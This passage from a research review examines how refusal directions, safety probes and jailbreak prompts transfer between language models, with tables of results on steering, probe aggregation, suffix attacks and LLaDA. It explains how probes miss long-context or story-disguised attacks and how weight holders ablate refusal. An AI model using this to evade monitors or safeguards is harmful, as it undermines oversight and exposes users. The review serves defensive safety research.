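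Here $h$ is the activation, $\hat{r}$ is the text direction, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant and $d$ is the distance from the corrected activation to the nearer of the text averages for accepted and refused prompts. Dividing by the length of $s$ cancels the score, so an image that scores barely above zero gets a push of length $d$, just as an obviously unsafe one does, although D'Incà and colleagues describe the strength as adaptive. The method is close to a detector with its threshold at zero, followed by steering.

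They asked five models to caption safe and unsafe images, and also measured accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a test of ordinary visual reasoning. Each cell gives the figures before and after steering:

| Model | Unsafe images refused | Safe images refused | MMMU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% | 26.5% → 26.6% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% | 34.8% → 34.8% |
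| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% | 36.5% → 36.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% | 39.3% → 39.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 35.6% → 24.5% |

Without the correction, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images. On videos paired with harmless-looking questions, steering raised the refusal rate from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL. Qwen3.5 lost almost a third of its MMMU-Pro score, though D'Incà and colleagues call this side effect modest.

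Because the text and the images pass through the same language model, these results don't show that separate models share a direction. They do illustrate a risk of reusing a probe in a new setting. The direction can still separate harmful from harmless inputs while the zero point of the scores shifts, and AUROC doesn't detect this shift because it depends only on the order of the scores. To reset the threshold, a developer needs harmless inputs from the new setting, which are much easier to collect than harmful ones.

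### What deployed probes need

The probes in the transfer experiments are simpler than those companies need. Kramár and colleagues worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens. A probe that averages its score over all tokens can miss a short harmful request in such a prompt. If it gives 100 harmful tokens a score of 8 each and 900,000 harmless ones a score of −1, the average is −0.999.

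They trained most of their probes on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much, and then tested them on long prompts made by surrounding requests with code:

| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of a linear score | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Average with learned weights | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Highest average over any 10 tokens | 3.03% | 1.23% |
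| Highest single token, for each of 20 learned scores | 0.0% | 82.14% |

The 10-token version, which they selected for further tests, computes

$$\max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}$$

where $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its learned weight. (The full probe combines ten such scores.) Bosco and Srinivasan found a related weakness in Falcon Mamba, where a suffix optimised against an averaging detector cut its detection rate from 100% to 0%. Giving high-scoring tokens more weight restored it to 100%, and so did resetting the threshold on harmless prompts.

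Transporting a probe like the one for Gemini need not make it slower to run. The probe passes each activation through a small neural network before scoring it, and the network's first step is to multiply the activation by a matrix $A$. If $M$ is the linear map between models, then $A(Mx) = (AM)x$, so the developer can compute $AM$ once and leave the rest of the probe unchanged. Accuracy is a bigger worry than speed. Bosco and Srinivasan fitted their maps on activations averaged over a prompt, where errors on individual tokens can cancel out, but a probe that takes a maximum over tokens could raise a false alarm because of a few badly mapped ones.

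The number of layers also matters. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* reports that Anthropic's probes read all layers and cover both the prompt and the reply, while the Gemini probes read one middle layer and cover only the prompt. Moving an all-layer probe from Llama to Falcon Mamba would require matching 32 layers with 64.

Deployment also requires a false alarm rate far below 5%. If 100 of a million requests were attacks, then at the rates in the few-label test, the transported direction would catch 74 attacks and the native one 63, each with about 50,000 false alarms. Ordinary traffic should trigger fewer, because XSTest's harmless prompts are meant to sound dangerous. Even so, Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when they set their thresholds.

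A less accurate probe can still be useful as the first stage of a cascade, in which a language model reviews only the cases the probe is uncertain about. Kramár and colleagues found that their selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier. Passing about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. In such a system, a probe transported from another model could provide some monitoring when a new model is released, until the developer has trained and tested one on the new model.

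Neither stage is reliable against an attacker who rewrites the request. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised short cyberattack requests as part of a story, the selected probe missed 42.46% of them and Flash missed 20.65%.

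## What sharing means for attacks that work on several models

How attackers could use a shared refusal signal depends on whether they have the target model's weights. With the weights, they can remove refusal from the model itself, but without them they can only send prompts, perhaps ones that already worked on another model.

Shared representations add little to the danger from people who have a model's weights. Arditi and colleagues needed only a few hundred prompts to find a refusal direction in each of 13 models, and anyone able to ablate a direction transported from another model could estimate the target model's own direction instead. Transporting a direction would take more work because it requires a second model and a map between the two. In Bosco and Srinivasan's tests, removing the transported direction also worked only about as well as removing the model's own. For models whose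 weights are private, however, a prompt found on an open model may be the attacker's best option, so shared representations could matter more.

### Why prompts can transfer when activation edits do not

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain the difference with two models that compute the same function in different coordinates:

$$f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x), \qquad \tilde f(x) = (Q^{\mathsf T}w)\cdot\big(Q^{-1}\phi(x)\big) = f(x)$$

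Here $\phi(x)$ is the first model's activation for input $x$, $w$ turns it into an output, and $Q$ is any invertible matrix. A change to the prompt has the same effect on both models. But adding a vector $\delta$ to the activations changes the first model's output by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot Q\delta$. Suppose $Q$ is a random rotation and $\delta$ is the most effective vector of its length for the first model. If the activations have 4,096 dimensions, the effect on the second model is typically about 1.6% of the effect on the first, because two random directions in that many dimensions are almost perpendicular.

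A map between the models would solve this problem, because adding $Q^{-1}\delta$ to the second model has the full effect, but the attacker would need access to that model's activations. Prompt transfer requires neither a map nor access to activations. A successful transfer shows that the two models respond alike, which they can do without having similar directions.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer, using eight language models and optimising vectors that enter a model in place of words. These vectors mostly failed on other models of the same width, but they transferred among 13 versions of one Llama model with 3 billion parameters, whose activations had average cosine similarities above 0.9. For independently developed models, the average was below 0.05, even though CKA, a similarity measure that ignores rotation, reached 0.99 for some of those pairs.

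### Similar models and shared weaknesses

Angell and colleagues provide the broadest evidence that jailbreak prompts transfer better between models with more similar representations. They tested 20 open transformers from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Combining 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests gave 10,329 adversarial prompts, and each model answered every prompt ten times. A judge scored the replies from 0 to 1 for how helpful and harmful they were.

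Angell and colleagues defined a prompt's strength on one model as its average score over the ten replies. They counted it as successful on another model if at least one reply there scored 0.5 or more. For each pair of models, they used AUROC to measure how well strength on one predicted success on the other, and averaged the two directions. They compared this average with the models' neighbour overlap on 10,000 harmless prompts.

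No highly similar pair of models showed weak transfer, so high similarity looks like a warning sign that an attack will work on both. Low similarity doesn't rule this out, because attacks also transferred well between some dissimilar pairs. Neighbour overlap could miss some models that respond alike, because the matrix $Q$ in the equation above need not preserve distances.

The AUROC does not measure how many attacks transfer. If only the strongest attack on the source worked on the target, the AUROC would still be 1.0. The 380 pairs also include each pair of models twice, once in each direction, so averaging the two directions leaves 190 distinct results. The trend was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but there were only six of these, which form 15 pairs, and three of the six were 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama.

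Models from the same family tend to share training data and methods, which could make them both similar and vulnerable to the same prompts. Angell and colleagues found that making two models more similar also made attacks transfer better between them, which suggests that shared family doesn't fully explain the link between similarity and transfer.

The score measures overall similarity on harmless prompts, so two models could score high and still refuse through unrelated mechanisms. Angell and colleagues also included no state-space or diffusion models.

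In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) collected 10,000 nonsense suffixes for each of four transformers and measured how far each suffix pushed a harmful prompt's activation away from the refusal direction. Suffixes that pushed it further were more likely to succeed in all four models, and the size of the push was the best predictor of success in three of them.

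Some suffixes also worked across models. For suffixes transferred from Llama 3.2 1B to Qwen2.5 3B, each extra standard deviation of push was associated with nearly four times the odds of success when the other measured features were at their averages. Very few suffixes worked from Qwen to Llama, and no feature significantly predicted success. A similarity score is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this difference.

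A suffix can work on two models if it moves each model's activations away from that model's own refusal direction. Attacks written in ordinary language may work differently. In Chua and colleagues' experiments on Llama, PAIR's successful rewordings of requests scored high on the refusal direction.

### Attacks that failed to transfer

Early successes with optimised suffixes led to a belief that one suffix could jailbreak almost any model. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested this on 13 open models. Suffixes optimised on the combinations of source models that had worked best in earlier research had no effect on average on the chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B. Suffixes did not transfer reliably even between Llama-2 7B and Llama-2 13B.

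Some of these failures are poor evidence of what the models share, because the attacks were weak to begin with. On Llama-2 13B, suffixes optimised for that model raised attack success by only four percentage points on average. Meade and colleagues don't claim that transferable suffixes cannot exist, and they reproduced an earlier transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Angell and colleagues later found that stronger attacks transfer better, which is consistent with some of the failures being due to weak attacks.

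Jailbreak images seemed to transfer even less. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) covers more than 40 models that accept both images and text. Images optimised to jailbreak some of them had little success on others. The exceptions were nearly identical models, such as two training checkpoints of the same model.

Gupta and colleagues later offered an explanation. All these models receive the same words, but each converts images into activations through its own separately trained adapter. An adversarial image therefore acts more like an edit to the activations than like a prompt. Just after the adapter, no two of the models they compared represented images similarly. Text suffixes did transfer between these models, although a single suffix could succeed on anywhere from 0% to 100% of requests, depending on the target. Success tended to be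 higher when the source and target used the same underlying language model.

### Same data, different weak points

Chang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a refusal direction can transfer between models that are vulnerable to different jailbreaks. In their models, a rotated direction from another pretraining run nearly always worked, but models from separate runs on the same data still differed in which jailbreaks they resisted.

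The table uses the full set of 150 models. A prompt is "reliable" if the model fails to refuse it at least 90% of the time. The middle column takes the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and gives their success on a second model relative to their success on the first. The last column covers pairs of attack templates whose success rates differed by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model.

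| What the two models share | Reliable prompts also reliable on the other | Relative success of the best tenth | Template order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 75.0% | 0.994 | 2.2% |
| The same data, but different runs | 60.9% | 0.931 | 25.3% |
| Neither | 58.7% | 0.919 | 26.6% |

Out of 91 attack templates, the one that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs. A safety test on one model is therefore a poor guide to which attack will work best on a model from a new run, even if the developer repeats the training recipe exactly.

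The results in the middle column are less reassuring for defenders, because an attacker with a few hundred strong prompts would lose only about 7% of their average success on a model from a new training run, and 8% if the training data changed too. The absolute rates should be treated with caution, because the classifier mistook many refusals for compliance. A correction based on human labels lowered the average non-refusal rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. All the models had 1 billion parameters and the same basic design, so commercial models from different companies may share fewer weaknesses.

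### Prompt attacks on LLaDA

For diffusion models, the evidence comes from running existing attack methods, not from reusing prompts made for another model. Shnaidman and colleagues tested optimised suffixes and PAIR, a conversational method, on LLaDA-8B-Instruct. The model gave stock refusals to 97% of plain harmful requests, 96% with optimised suffixes and 34% with PAIR. But Llama Guard 2 rated 64% of the replies to PAIR as safe, so at least 30 of the 100 replies were neither stock refusals nor rated unsafe.

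Shnaidman and colleagues infer that suffix methods designed for next-token prediction transfer poorly to diffusion models. This is plausible, since these methods depend on how a left-to-right model predicts the start of its reply, while PAIR needs only the text of the replies. But Shnaidman and colleagues did not run the same test on a comparable left-to-right model. Meade and colleagues also had trouble finding effective suffixes for Llama-2 13B, a left-to-right model, so LLaDA's resistance could come from its safety training instead of its diffusion design.

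In both cases, the method searched for prompts that would work on LLaDA. The 96% therefore doesn't measure whether a prompt that already works on Llama would also work on LLaDA, and the 34% doesn't show that the two models share a weakness. To find out, researchers would have to give both models the same fixed set of prompts and check whether their failures overlap as much as those of two transformers.

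In Bosco and Srinivasan's experiments, prefix injection worked as often on undefended Falcon Mamba, a state-space model, as on undefended Mistral, but much less often on Llama. This suggests that replacing attention doesn't protect a model from this attack.

### Whether defenders or attackers gain more

When the developer keeps the weights private, shared representations probably help attackers more than defenders. A defender can train a new probe on the new model, so reusing an old one only saves some effort and slightly improves accuracy when labels are scarce. An attacker can't train anything on a private model and has to rely on what they can learn about it from other models.

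Attackers also need only one success, so transfer can be dangerous even when it is unreliable. If 50 prompts each had a 5% chance of working on the target, and the chances were independent, at least one would work 92% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because prompts that exploit the same weakness tend to fail together. It is much less certain how much of this danger comes from shared refusal signals, because Angell and colleagues measured similarity in general.

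Defenders may be able to use transfer too. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) examines whether small draft models could screen prompts before they reach the main model. If an attack on the large model also worked on the small one, the small model's unsafe draft would reveal it. The paper illustrates transfer with a prompt that drew unsafe replies from both Llama-3 70B and OPT-125m. OPT-125m has had no safety training, so the prompt had little to overcome. That could help with screening, since a model that answers everything may expose a harmful request whether or not the attack transfers.

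Angell and colleagues conclude that developers should put more effort into safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers that check its inputs and outputs. Developers can audit and update these without retraining the model, and a classifier, unlike the model, does not have to balance being helpful against being harmless while writing a reply.

How much protection a classifier adds depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the model. If, for example, 20% of attacks get past the model's own refusals and the classifier misses 10% of all attacks, then 2% get past both when the failures are independent, but 10% do when every attack the classifier misses also gets past the model's refusals.

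A separate classifier can also perform worse than a probe inside the model, as Llama Guard did on Zhao and colleagues' persuasive jailbreaks of Qwen2. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that a classifier built from the main model's own pretraining run might share many of its weak points, and that a new pretraining run would help more than new data. A classifier with a different architecture might fail on yet other attacks, but nobody has yet compared a Mamba classifier with a transformer one in this way.

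External safeguards work only while the developer controls how the model runs. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the classifier.
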